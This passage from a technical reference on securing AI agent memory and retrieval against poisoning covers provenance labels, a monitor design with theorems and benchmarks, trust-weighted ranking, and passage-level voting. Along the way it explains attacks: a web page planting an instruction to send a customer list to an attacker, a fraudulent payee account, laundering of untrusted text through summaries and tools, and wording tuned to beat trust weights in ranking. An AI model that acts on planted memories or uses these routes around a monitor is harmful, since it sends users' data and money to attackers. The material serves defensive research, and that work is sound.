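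### Applying this to document collections

A retrieval corpus needs the same record for each document, and every passage should inherit its document's label. The builder starts with a list of approved sources, chosen according to who can edit them. A folder that only the finance team can edit might qualify, but one that accepts uploads from all staff would not. An agent may still search unapproved sources for background, as long as passages from them can't authorise an action.

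Edits to an approved source need their own review. A builder can pin a document by recording the hash of the approved version and serving passages only from that version. When somebody edits the travel policy, the new hash doesn't match, so the agent keeps using the old policy until a second person has reviewed the change.

The reviewer should compare the old and new extracted text as well as the visible pages. Separate hashes for the file and the extracted text are worth recording, since an update to the extraction tool can change the text without changing the file.

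Pinning makes urgent corrections wait for review, and any false statement the reviewer misses stays in the approved version. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that current defences typically check entries when they are written and don't reassess them. It recommends version history, expiry dates and the ability to roll back. An expiry date on each approval would force somebody to look at the document again.

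### Three forms of laundering

Laundering makes text of untrusted origin look trusted. Louck describes three forms of it, which all work without breaking any cryptography:

- The agent rewrites untrusted text in its own words, so the result looks like the agent's own memory.
- A trusted tool repeats untrusted text. For example, a company's document reader returns an attacker's invoice, and the agent treats the account number as coming from the company's tool.
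- An attacker plants several entries that agree with each other, so that a check for agreement mistakes them for independent confirmation.

Louck illustrates the first form with an agent that, during research, reads a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves a note about the page in its own words. The note might read like a company procedure for backups, and a simple memory system would record the agent as its author. Weeks later, the user asks about backups in a separate session, and the agent retrieves the note and sends the list to the attacker. The note would pass checks on its wording and signature, because it reads like an ordinary procedure and is signed with the agent's valid key, so only a link to the web page would reveal the problem.

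Xu and colleagues measured how often this loss of origin happens. Their laundering rate is the share of malicious cases in which the saved memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similarly authoritative. When a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote memories from one set of tasks, the rate was 99.0%, but only 8.3% of attacks led to the harmful action. Counting only harmful actions would therefore have missed most of the mislabelled memories.

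This can happen even in an agent without long-term memory. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that every long session requires compaction, which merges text from all sources into one summary. A builder can add a check where a memory manager decides what to store, but a summariser has to process the whole context. The storage program should therefore label session summaries the same way it labels other derived entries.

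### Louck's design step by step

Louck's design is called TMA-NM, for Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable. A program outside the language model, which Louck calls the monitor, handles each entry as follows:

1. The monitor sets the entry's authority from its channel when the agent saves it. Untrusted outside text can't support any consequential action, an agent's own notes can inform answers, and text from the user or an approved tool can support actions.
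2. The monitor gives any derived entry the label of its least trusted source. A summary of nine company documents and one web page is therefore untrusted.
3. The monitor applies the same rule to tools. It trusts a tool's output only if the tool is on an approved list and everything the agent passed to it was trusted.
4. Before a consequential action, such as a payment, the monitor checks whether an untrusted entry supplied the important value, such as the payee's account. If so, the action needs confirmation from two independent trusted sources or a fresh approval from the user.
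5. The monitor records its decisions in a hash chain.

The second step stops untrusted content from being treated as trusted after it is summarised, and the third does the same for content that passes through a tool. Planted entries that agree with each other fail at the fourth step because none of them is a trusted source.

The rule in the second step can be too broad. If the agent summarises the user's seat preference and a web page in one note, the whole note becomes untrusted. Xu and colleagues apply a similar rule to each claim separately, so the seat preference would keep its higher label. Storing one fact per entry has much the same effect and is easier to build.

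The third step depends heavily on the approved list. If suppliers can edit their own entries in a database, the agent may send a trusted query and receive an account number that an attacker entered. Tracking what goes into the tool won't reveal this. A builder should approve a tool only if the people who can edit its data are also trusted, and may need to decide this separately for each field.

### Checking a changed payee account

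Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice for £4,200. The agent retrieves the memory about the new bank account and proposes a payment to it. The monitor reads the account number v from the proposed payment and makes two lists. U contains the untrusted entries that led to v, and C contains the independent trusted sources that confirm v. The rule is

allow the payment if U is empty, or |C| ≥ 2, or the user has approved this exact payment

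where |C| is the number of sources in C. Here U contains the saved email, so the payment needs two confirmations or an approval.

| Evidence for the account | Confirmations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The email alone | 0 | The agent asks the user |
| The email, nine similar emails and a web page | 0 | The agent asks the user |
| The email and the company's supplier register | 1 | The agent asks the user |
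| The email, the register and a second database copied from it | 1 | The agent asks the user |
| The email, the register and the bank's confirmation service | 2 | The agent pays |
| The user typed the account number today, and no untrusted entry supplied it | Not needed | The agent pays |

Louck treats two sources as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, different administrators and no shared source of data. The last condition is easy to violate without noticing. For example, the register provides no independent confirmation if an employee updated it after receiving the same fraudulent email.

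When the user approves the payment, the monitor issues a token tied to the tool, the account, the amount, a time and a random number. If anything changes the account after approval, the token no longer matches and the monitor blocks the payment. The random number prevents an attacker from using the token for a second payment.

The token ensures that the agent does what the user approved, but it doesn't help the user decide whether to approve it. An approval screen should show the old account, the new one and where the change came from. Calling the supplier on a number already on file would be better still.

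### The three theorems

Louck supports the design with three theorems about a simplified model of an agent's memory. Trust levels have the order untrusted ⊏ agent ⊏ trusted, and a defence D assigns one of these levels to every entry x. A defence is malleable if some laundering step τ raises an entry's level without anyone trusted agreeing to it:

D(τ(x)) ⊐ D(x)

The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. A program called a model checker examined every state this small system can reach.

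- Theorem 1 concerns defences that decide from an entry's content, or from a link to its source that can be worked out from the content. Each of them allows at least one successful attack, in which the agent stores untrusted text, rewrites it and then acts on it.
- Theorem 2 holds that without labels set at the time of writing, an attack can succeed in this model.
- Theorem 3 holds that Louck's rule prevents every such attack in all 3,270 reachable states.

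Louck also argues that the third result holds for any number of entries and sessions. Louck used the model checker to confirm that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one, but argued by hand that the system's size doesn't matter. Louck leaves a fully machine-checked proof to future work.

The third theorem mainly confirms that no other step in the model bypasses the check, because the model's condition for taking an action is the same as its definition of security. This is useful because real systems often fail through such bypasses. The theorem doesn't show that a real monitor will label entries correctly or detect which of them influenced an action.

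### The benchmark

Louck tested the design on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scenarios covered twelve fields, such as finance and healthcare, and five kinds of action, such as payments and data transfers. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action. The laundering column in the table below averages the results for the three forms of laundering.

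| Defence | Direct attack success | Laundering success | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Capability control | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Louck's design | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 68% in Louck's headline comparison is also the attack success rate with no defence, so two of the three existing types of defence made no difference to laundering. Louck's design stopped all 192 attempts on each of the four routes. With that many attempts, the true attack success rate on each route could still be about 2%.

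Together, the last two columns show that the design allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed, but none of the unconfirmed ones without the user's approval. With the threshold at two, a legitimate action with only one confirming source always led to a request for approval. Louck didn't measure how often two independent sources exist in practice. They may be rare in many small companies, and users who see constant requests may start approving them without reading them.

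A separate test removed parts of the design one at a time. Without the labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Without the rule about confirmations, no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the log changed neither figure, since the log is for later audits.

Louck also reproduced four published attacks, including MemoryGraft, which plants records of supposedly successful work. The attacks succeeded in 38.2% of attempts without a defence and in none of 1,152 attempts with the new design. The agent completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks in both cases. When Louck connected the monitor to Mem0, which rewrites memories before storing them, attack success fell from 50.0% to zero in 96 attempts. The labels survived this rewriting because the monitor kept them in its own record.

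### How fair were the comparisons?

Louck designed the defence, the benchmark and the rival defences' rules, and the details of those rules matter a great deal.

The content-scoring rule allowed an action if any supporting entry looked harmless or if two entries agreed. Such a rule is almost bound to fail when an attacker plants entries that agree. In a later test on three models, Louck used a language model to score each memory for maliciousness. At one setting, it allowed every legitimate action and let through 25.9% of laundering attacks, compared with 55.6% at the most permissive setting. It stopped every attack only when it also blocked every legitimate action. Content checks therefore can't replace labels, but they are more useful than the 68% figure suggests.

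The capability-control rule treated everything in memory as trustworthy, so even direct attacks got through. Jiang and colleagues point out that this result for the version Louck tested doesn't show that every system of this type would fail.

The lineage rule treated an entry as trusted if it had no clear link to an untrusted source. Louck also tested a stricter version that refused such entries. It reduced the success rate of laundering by summary from 78% to zero, but laundering through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time. The stricter rule also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

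### What the design depends on

Louck states that the guarantee holds only if the labels are correct. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of missing and incorrect labels on their own system, which has a similar action check and also allowed no attacks when its labels were intact. With 20% of the origin information missing, still no attacks succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went ahead. Forged labels did more harm. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when 10% of actions had a risk label that was too low, 11.2% did. The protection weakened roughly in line with the share of bad labels, which suggests that a few errors won't make it collapse. An attacker who can choose which labels to forge would do better than these averages.

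An attacker can also take control of a trusted source. In Louck's tests on three models, one compromised source was not enough for an attack, but two independent ones raised the success rate to 67%. Two compromised sources with the same administrator had the same effect when the monitor counted them separately, but no effect when it counted them as one source. Requiring three confirmations stopped the attack with two compromised sources. Louck recommends three confirmations for large payments and permission changes, with direct user approval for the most serious actions.

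The monitor must also identify which entry supplied the value in a proposed action. In some of the supporting tests it did this by comparing text, and Louck concedes that an attacker could evade that method by disguising the value. The agent might also assemble an account number from fragments in several entries. Some harmful actions have no value to trace. AgentPoison's planted examples led a driving agent to stop suddenly, and it isn't clear which field of a "stop" command the monitor would examine.

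Finally, the design doesn't prevent biased answers. The agent can still read an untrusted memory and recommend the attacker's product or repeat a false medical claim. The user may then act on the advice, and the monitor doesn't check that decision. Showing the source next to the answer helps, but Louck found that biased answers remained common under every defence in the benchmark.

### MemLineage's weighted links

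Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage also restricts what derived entries can authorise, but it first estimates how much each parent influenced the new entry. It gives every entry a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so higher numbers mean less trust. Each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w between 0 and 1. The new entry's level is

trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

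where τ is a threshold set by the builder. If no parent exceeds the threshold, the new entry counts as trusted.

Suppose the agent writes a note after reading a company policy (level 0, weight 0.9) and a web page (level 3, weight 0.2). With τ = 0.1, the note gets level 3, but with τ = 0.3 the web page no longer counts and the note gets level 0. An attacker therefore benefits from making the planted text seem less influential than it was. Ouyang and Hou confirmed that a case like this gets past the default settings.

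Repeated summaries cause a similar problem. If the estimated weight is 0.9 at the first rewrite and falls by 30% with each later one, it is about 0.22 at the fifth. A threshold of 0.3 would detect the link to the original web page at the first rewrite but miss it at the fifth.

Giving every retrieved parent a weight of 1 avoids both problems, and MemLineage offers this as its simplest option. The links then come from the retrieval log rather than the text, so Louck's first theorem probably doesn't apply to them. The remaining danger is that the agent saves an entry without recording any parents, because the default settings treat such an entry as trusted. A strict setting refuses sensitive actions based on these entries, but in Ouyang and Hou's tests it also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had saved directly. A channel label would prevent this mistake by showing that the instruction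 came from the user.

Unlike Louck's design, MemLineage's action check examines each part of an action separately and can replace an untrusted value with a trusted one. If a planted note changes the recipient of a payment but a trusted bill contains the right one, the check corrects the recipient and lets the payment proceed. In 13 simulated actions that mixed trusted and untrusted information, this method blocked every value the attacker supplied and completed nine actions. A simpler rule that refused any action with untrusted text in the context completed none.

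The tests with real models were small. Ouyang and Hou ran six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, on an agent they had made vulnerable on purpose. The attack succeeded on all six without a defence and on none with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six user tasks when the check only refused bad payments, and four when it could repair them. The trusted values came from the benchmark's answers, but a real company would need another reliable source for them. The checks took less than a millisecond, so speed is not an obstacle.

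### CaMeL and keeping untrusted text from the planner

CaMeL, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, restricts what the planning model can read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that CaMeL uses two language models. One plans the task and chooses the tools without seeing untrusted text. The other reads that text but, in the general form of this pattern, cannot control tools. The planner can pass along a value such as "the account number in this email" without seeing it. According to Jiang and colleagues, CaMeL also gives data permissions that determine where it may go, and can ask the user to confirm.

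FIDES, a related system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data as trusted or untrusted and carries the labels through the agent's plan. Both systems track data within a task, but a poisoned memory may return weeks later. Ouyang and Hou note that FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run. If an agent saves a note from a web page, the next run has no record of where the note came from. A builder who uses either system should save the labels with the memory and restore them when the agent retrieves it.

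Jiang and colleagues extended the approach to memory in PerMIT. The planner can't read an untrusted memory until a person or a checking model has approved its exact content. This gives some protection against biased answers, which Louck's design isn't meant to provide, but an approved false statement can still influence the agent. PerMIT also treats all tool output as untrusted, so it needs no list of approved tools. Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT against Trojan Hippo, an attack that plants a dormant memory to steal data, and no attempt succeeded.

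These controls require more reviewing, and hiding text can also make an agent less capable. Jiang and colleagues cite a test on changing, unpredictable tasks, none of which the CaMeL configurations completed. PerMIT reduces the number of approval requests by letting the agent reuse an approval for the same value and tool, which is convenient when a company pays the same supplier every month. But each approval covers a single value, not the whole payment. If the user has approved two accounts and two amounts for the payment tool, the agent could later send the larger amount to the wrong account without asking again. Louck's single-use token would require a new approval, so it is safer for payments, while reusable approvals suit actions that are easy to undo.

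## Ranking retrieved entries by the trust placed in their source

A check on payments does not stop an agent from reading a false memory and repeating it in an answer. To limit that, a builder can use origin labels earlier, when the retriever chooses which entries the model will read. The usual method adds a trust score to the similarity score, so an entry from a trusted source ranks above an equally similar one from an unknown source.

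### Adding trust to similarity

Aegis, the memory system that Karunanidhi tested, ranks entries this way. It retrieves more candidates than the model will read, scores each one and keeps the best. Apart from three further terms, for an entry's past usefulness, its age and details of its provenance, the score is

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

where w_s and w_t are weights that the builder chooses. Trust is a fixed number for each label: 0 for untrusted, 0.5 for unknown, 0.7 for internal (which includes the user's own conversations), 0.85 for privileged and 1 for system text.

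Systems outside agent memory use similar scores. *RAVE* (2025), a system for detecting verifiable claims, scores each snippet as 0.6 times its relevance plus 0.4 times the credibility of its web domain. Tran and colleagues list RAGRank, which includes a source's authority in the retrieval score.

### How large a lead beats the trust term

Because the score is a sum, enough similarity can make up for a lack of trust. Suppose an untrusted entry has similarity s₁ and trust t₁, and a trusted entry has similarity s₂ and trust t₂. The untrusted entry ranks higher if

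w_s s₁ + w_t t₁ > w_s s₂ + w_t t₂

Moving the trust terms to one side and dividing by w_s gives

s₁ − s₂ > w_t (t₂ − t₁) / w_s

The right-hand side is the margin, the lead in similarity that an untrusted entry needs. (Karunanidhi's text prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the paper's figure and calculations have it right.)

Aegis shipped with a trust weight (w_t) of 0.15 and a similarity weight (w_s) of 0.60, and Karunanidhi also tested 0.35 and 0.45. Internal and untrusted entries differ by 0.7 in trust. If their scores are otherwise equal, an untrusted entry outranks an internal one when its similarity lead exceeds 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175 with the shipped weights, or 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544 with the others. In Karunanidhi's experiment, planted statements led the genuine evidence by 0.32 in similarity just by reusing the wording of the question. That lead exceeds the threshold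 for the shipped weights but not for the others.

The table scores four entries whose similarities are invented, except that the first two differ by 0.32.

| Entry | Similarity | Trust | Score, shipped weights | Score, higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted statement, untrusted | 0.82 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| True answer, internal | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| True answer, untrusted | 0.50 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.225 |
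| Irrelevant remark, internal | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.165 | 0.290 |

With the shipped weights, the planted statement outranks the true answer, 0.492 to 0.405. With the higher trust weight, it ranks below the true answer, 0.369 to 0.470, as the builder wants. But a true statement from the same channel with the same similarity of 0.82 would also score 0.369 and lose. A true untrusted answer with a similarity of 0.50 does even worse, ranking below an irrelevant internal remark.

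### Accuracy under attack

Karunanidhi measured the effect on the 120 LongMemEval questions, each with its own store of about 250 exchanges. Each store contained three of the 360 false statements that had passed the screening pipeline, about 1.2% of the store. The planted statements were labeled untrusted, and the genuine conversation was labeled internal. Claude Sonnet 5 answered each question using only the 15 highest-ranked entries.

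Utility retained is the accuracy that an agent keeps under attack, as a share of its accuracy without one.

| Store and trust weight | Accuracy | Utility retained | Planted share of retrieved entries | Planted entry ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, no trust term | 0.300 | 35% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned, w_t = 0.15 | 0.317 | 37% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Poisoned, w_t = 0.35 | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

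A planted share of 20% is three entries in 15, so without a trust term all the attacker's entries reached the model every time. The product's default trust weight moved them slightly down the list but kept none of them out. It added two correct answers in 120 questions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.80). Karunanidhi, whose product it is, reports this as a failure of the default setting and says the weight came from intuition rather than from the margin formula.

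The higher weight helped (p = 0.0015), but the agent still lost almost half of its accuracy. An average of 1.3 planted entries per question got through.

### When honest text is also untrusted

In this experiment, every planted entry was labeled untrusted and nothing else was, so the label alone was enough to identify the planted entries. Karunanidhi therefore built two more collections in which some harmless text also carried the untrusted label.

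In one test, Karunanidhi labelled as untrusted a random fifth of the exchanges that did not contain the answer, and the attacker then planted the same false statements, so about 94% of the untrusted text was harmless. In the other test, he planted nothing and labelled the exchanges that contained the answers as untrusted.

| Collection and trust weight | Accuracy | Evidence retrieved | Harmless untrusted share of retrieved entries |
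|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmless untrusted text, no trust term | 0.317 | 99.2% | 6.6% |
| Mostly harmless untrusted text, w_t = 0.35 | 0.700 | 99.2% | 0% |
| Untrusted answers, no trust term | 0.858 | 99.2% | 50.7% |
| Untrusted answers, w_t = 0.35 | 0.042 | 0% | 0% |

The rise from 0.317 to 0.700 shows that the trust term can work when most untrusted text is harmless. But it also makes the method look better than it is, as Karunanidhi acknowledges, because the untrusted exchanges never held an answer. Removing them eliminated distractions as well as attacks.

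Accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.042 when the answer was in untrusted text. The retriever found no evidence for any of the 120 questions, and the agent got five right. In 96.2% of its answers it said that it didn't know, which is better than making something up. An attacker could exploit this weakness by routing genuine information through an untrusted channel. A cautious colleague who labels a useful data feed as untrusted would do the same damage by accident.

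Few real stores have all their answers in untrusted text. Karunanidhi estimates that if 10% of the evidence is untrusted, the agent loses about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. That is reasonable for questions that depend on a single entry. A question that needs three entries fails if any is missing, which happens about 27% of the time when 10% of entries are missing at random.

### Is the higher weight really a filter?

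At the higher weight, even an untrusted entry with a perfect similarity of 1 scores 0.45, so any internal entry with a similarity above about 0.46 outranks it. Karunanidhi therefore calls this weight "a hard exclusion filter wearing the costume of a soft one", but the model reads 15 entries, so an untrusted entry is excluded only when at least 15 internal entries outrank it.

This explains why some planted statements got through in the main experiment, while no true answer from an untrusted source did in the later one. A planted statement with a similarity of 0.82 ranks below only those internal entries with a similarity above 0.28, and some stores may hold fewer than 15 of them. A true answer with a similarity of 0.50 ranks below every internal entry that has any similarity to the question. At this setting, the ranking therefore favors an attacker who copies the user's wording over an honest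 source that doesn't.

Gaps of this kind should be more common in triggered attacks, though Karunanidhi tested only attacks without triggers. An AgentPoison trigger moves the request away from normal text, so few legitimate entries are close enough to compete. In the invoice example at the start of this reference, the triggered request has a similarity of 0.96 and 0.94 to the two planted entries, 0.60 to the approval procedure and below zero to the other legitimate entries. With the higher trust weight, the approval procedure ranks first with a score of 0.515, but a planted entry still ranks second with 0.432 because the earlier payment scores only 0.119.

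### Does any weight work?

Karunanidhi concludes that, for this type of score and the similarities measured, no weight on the trust term is usable. A weight large enough to offset the attacker's advantage in similarity also excludes legitimate text from untrusted sources, because that advantage is about as large as the normal spread of similarities in the store.

Karunanidhi tested only two weights, and the attacker's lead of 0.32 falls between their margins. A weight in between can narrowly keep the attack out of first place, but it still pushes true untrusted answers down the ranking. For example, w_t = 0.25 and w_s = 0.50 give a margin of 0.35, so the planted statement from the earlier table scores 0.410 and the true internal answer 0.425. But a true untrusted answer with a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.250, which is below any internal entry with a similarity above 0.15, and a store of 250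 exchanges with the same user probably contains at least 15 such entries. The arithmetic supports the conclusion for this store, although nobody has confirmed it by experiment at intermediate weights.

This may not hold elsewhere, because all the results come from one memory system, one embedding model and one model reading the entries. An honest untrusted entry has a better chance of being retrieved if the encoder spreads similarities more widely or the store has little trusted text on the subject. A builder can check this by measuring how similar a sample of real questions is to the answers and to the fifteenth-best trusted entry. But an attacker who refined the wording against the retriever could gain more than 0.32.

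The trust values need the same check as the weights. Aegis gives unlabelled text, whose origin is unknown, a trust of 0.5, only 0.2 below internal text. Even with the higher trust weight, the margin for such text is 0.35 × 0.2 / 0.45, or about 0.156. This is smaller than the 0.175 margin of the default setting, which failed, and planted statements with a lead of 0.32 would easily exceed it. Giving unlabelled text the same trust as untrusted text removes the advantage an attacker gets from a missing label.

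### Multiplying instead of adding

Some systems multiply similarity by trust. If untrusted entries have a factor of 0.6 and trusted ones a factor of 1, the planted statement scores 0.82 × 0.6 = 0.492 and ranks just below the trusted true answer at 0.50. A true but untrusted answer with a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.30, so the only trusted entries that outrank it are those with a similarity above 0.30. With the middle weights in the additive score, trusted entries outranked it at any similarity above 0.15. Multiplication therefore penalizes true untrusted entries a little less, but a builder still has to balance the risk of ranking planted entries too high against the risk of ranking true untrusted ones too low.

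*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested multiplying each document's score by a trust factor for its source, using 120 health documents, ten of which contained planted false claims. The factors ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for text written by AI. Averaged over ten queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of planted documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28 (from 16 of 50 places to 14), and it rose for two of the queries.

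They suggest that reweighting pushed out harmless documents that also came from weak sources and let planted ones move up. All the planted documents were correctly labeled with their weak source types, which should have made them easy to demote. The method chose from only the 15 most similar documents, so there may not have been enough from strong sources to fill the list. The result is tentative because it rests on ten queries with no significance test, but it shows that better search results are poor evidence of better security.

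In *MAP-Graph*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) calculate trust from an entry's whole history, so a summary of a poisoned page inherits a penalty. They first remove entries that the agent has no permission to read, then multiply the similarity of each remaining entry by its trust. They keep these steps separate because a similar enough entry could overcome even a large penalty for missing permission, while a filter on trust would discard evidence that is merely less reliable.

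MAP-Graph also requires more trust when more is at stake. An answer needs a supporting entry with a trust score of at least 0.30, most actions need 0.60 and high-risk actions need 0.85. On 2,700 synthetic tasks, the system made exactly the right decision 72.7% of the time. Its success rate was 95.0% when cautious responses, such as an unneeded request for review, also counted as successes.

### Trust scores that change

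A fixed score for each channel gives careless and careful sources the same trust, so some systems adjust trust based on experience. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) ranks memories by relevance, past usefulness and trust, minus a penalty for risk. It raises trust by 0.03 after a successful task and lowers it by 0.05 after a failure. If no memory is similar enough to the request, the agent answers without using memories, a sensible rule for any retriever.

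Lowering trust in small steps is too slow to stop attacks that need only a few entries. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), every agent that writes to the store starts with a trust of 1, and the system blocks it from writing once its trust falls below 0.3. Flagged content lowers trust by 0.03, and the reduction shrinks slightly with each further signal. By that formula, an agent could make about 26 flagged writes in a row before the block took effect. AgentPoison planted between 2 and 20 entries per agent, and well-disguised entries might raise no flags at all. A dormant entry can gain trust if the agent retrieves it during tasks that go well.

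Lowering trust in entries as they age favours the attacker, because a planted entry is usually newer than the fact it contradicts. For example, a supplier's bank account may stay the same for ten years, and a fraudulent change will be the most recent entry about it. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) lowers trust with age because old information is more likely to be out of date. Builders should limit this to subjects that change often.

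Trust based on wording is easy to manipulate. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, estimated reliability from how confident a statement sounded, and a confidently phrased false one scored 0.96. Singh's remedy is to set

trust = min(source trust, content trust)

so that hesitant wording can lower an entry's trust but confident wording can't raise it above the level of its source. In a controlled test that flooded the memory with false entries, the attack never succeeded against this rule and always succeeded against simple alternatives. The rule depends on following untrusted text through summaries and tools, which Singh describes but did not build.

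### Filtering before ranking

A hard filter removes entries before the retriever compares them, so a removed entry can't be retrieved however similar it is to the query. This does no harm if everything the agent needs passes the filter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, limited each search to the memories of the person the question concerned. Over 3,767 questions, the share of required evidence that appeared in the top 20 results rose from 0.432 to 0.533, and the system made 98.3% fewer similarity comparisons. All the required evidence was in that person's memories by design, so the filter could not have removed any.

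A trust filter has no such guarantee, as the collection with untrusted answers shows. It also requires reliable proof of where text came from. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) points out that admitting text only from vetted sources shifts the problem to verifying identity, which open channels usually have no means to do. A hard trust filter therefore works better for a narrow task with a complete set of approved documents, such as looking up spending limits, than for an assistant that answers questions about its user's email.

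*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) filters entries by what each may be used for. It ranks stored claims by how strongly they would bind the agent, from description through attribute, preference and rule to permission. Text from a web page or email counts only as a description, whatever it claims to be, unless the user explicitly asks the agent to keep it as something stronger. A language model reads the request without any memories and decides which level the answer needs. If a stored page states that the company has approved a supplier, the agent can retrieve it to answer "What did that page say?" but not "Have we approved this supplier?"

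They tested the design on MPBench, the benchmark of attacks on agent memory, and counted an attack as successful if the agent's later answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory. They also measured how often the agent recalled something a user had explicitly asked it to remember.

| Defence, with GPT-5.6-terra | Attack success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% |
| Louck's design | 2.7% | 9.6% |
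| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% |

Louck's design stopped slightly more attacks than SAFE-Mem with each of the other three models, but its recall never exceeded 9.6%. This may not be a fair test, because Louck meant the design to control actions while letting the agent read untrusted text freely. SAFE-Mem also had an advantage in recall because it gave the model four claims and up to four passages of original text, while the other systems gave it four facts. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that filtering by use keeps much more useful memory than filtering by source alone. Filtering by use works only if the language model correctly judges what the request needs.

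### Searching trusted and untrusted text separately

A builder can also search trusted and untrusted entries separately. Entries then compete only within their own group, so an attacker can't displace trusted entries, and a legitimate email won't be displaced by a trusted entry.

Keeping true entries in the results is not enough, because if both sets of results go into the same prompt, the model may still believe the false one. In Karunanidhi's collection with mostly harmless untrusted text, the retriever without a trust term found the true evidence for 99.2% of questions, yet the model's accuracy was only 0.317.

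PerMIT, a design by Jiang and colleagues, hides untrusted memories from the planning model and keeps the searches of trusted and untrusted entries separate throughout. A dedicated reader handles only the untrusted entries. It prints parts of the store, passes long entries to further model calls and builds its answer in steps, up to a fixed limit. It can therefore search a store much larger than a model could read at once, but it needs several model calls where ordinary retrieval needs none.

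### Capping the share of untrusted entries

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the retrieved entries can be untrusted, while reserving some places for them. Planted text could not exceed that limit, however similar it was to the query, and harmless untrusted text could still be retrieved. Karunanidhi did not build or test this design, and says the results suggest it but do not directly support it.

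The size of the cap matters more than the proposal implies. With no defence, the three planted entries made up 20% of the results, so a 20% cap would have changed nothing in that experiment. A cap of one entry in 15 would have removed two of the three. With the higher trust weight, an average of 1.3 planted entries still reached the model and accuracy was 0.475, which gives a rough idea of what such a cap might achieve. A strict limit of one could do better or worse, because some questions may have had three planted entries and others none.

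The reserved places go to the untrusted entries most similar to the query, and planted text is designed to be similar. If an honest email has a similarity of 0.50 and three planted ones have 0.82, a cap of three lets in all the planted emails and leaves out the honest one. Karunanidhi's claim that a quota can't drive genuine evidence to zero holds only for trusted evidence, or for untrusted evidence that no attacker is competing with. Limiting each sender or website to one reserved place would help, provided the attacker can't easily create more senders.

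Choosing varied entries does not replace such a limit. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) tested MMR, which favours results unlike those already chosen. With five planted documents per query, exposure to them stayed at 100% on one collection and 91% on another.

A builder trying a cap could start with two searches, a single place for untrusted text, and a visible source label on every entry. The test should include questions whose true answer comes through the same untrusted channel as the planted false ones. Karunanidhi's collections don't cover that case, which is where a cap is most likely to fail.

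## Cross-checking retrieved entries before the model uses them

A cap on untrusted entries still lets some planted text reach the model. Read-time checks can limit the damage by comparing the retrieved entries with each other, or by altering an entry to see whether its ranking depends on a few words. These checks don't need origin labels, so they also work on a store with no record of where its entries came from. But most of them need legitimate entries for comparison, so they don't work if an attacker fills the results with planted ones.

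### Answering from each passage separately

Standard RAG puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a single malicious passage can change what the model makes of the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, which keeps passages apart:

1. A program divides the passages into groups that don't overlap. A group can be a single passage.
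2. The language model answers the question from each group alone.
3. The program combines the answers in a way that limits how much any one of them can contribute.

Free-text answers are hard to combine because "£150" and "The limit is £150 a night" are the same answer in different words. In one version of RobustRAG, the program extracts keywords from every answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. The model then writes a final answer from the frequent keywords, without seeing the passages again. In the other version, the model computes next-token probabilities separately for each group of passages at every step of writing, and the program chooses a token from the combined probabilities. No probability can exceed 1, so one malicious passage has limited influence however forceful its wording.

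Larger groups of passages need fewer model calls, but one poisoned passage corrupts the answer for its whole group. With six passages in three pairs, a single poisoned passage corrupts one answer in three, instead of one in six when each passage is used alone.

### A vote over five passages

Suppose an employee asks a travel assistant for the nightly hotel limit. The true limit is £150, but an attacker wants the assistant to say £900. The assistant retrieves five passages, generates an answer from each one separately, and returns the most common answer. In the last column, one of the honest passages doesn't mention the limit, so it adds no answer to the count.

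| Poisoned passages | Votes for £150 | Votes for £900 | Result | Result with one honest passage silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | £150 | £150, by 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | £150 | Tie, 2 to 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | £900 | £900, by 3 to 1 |

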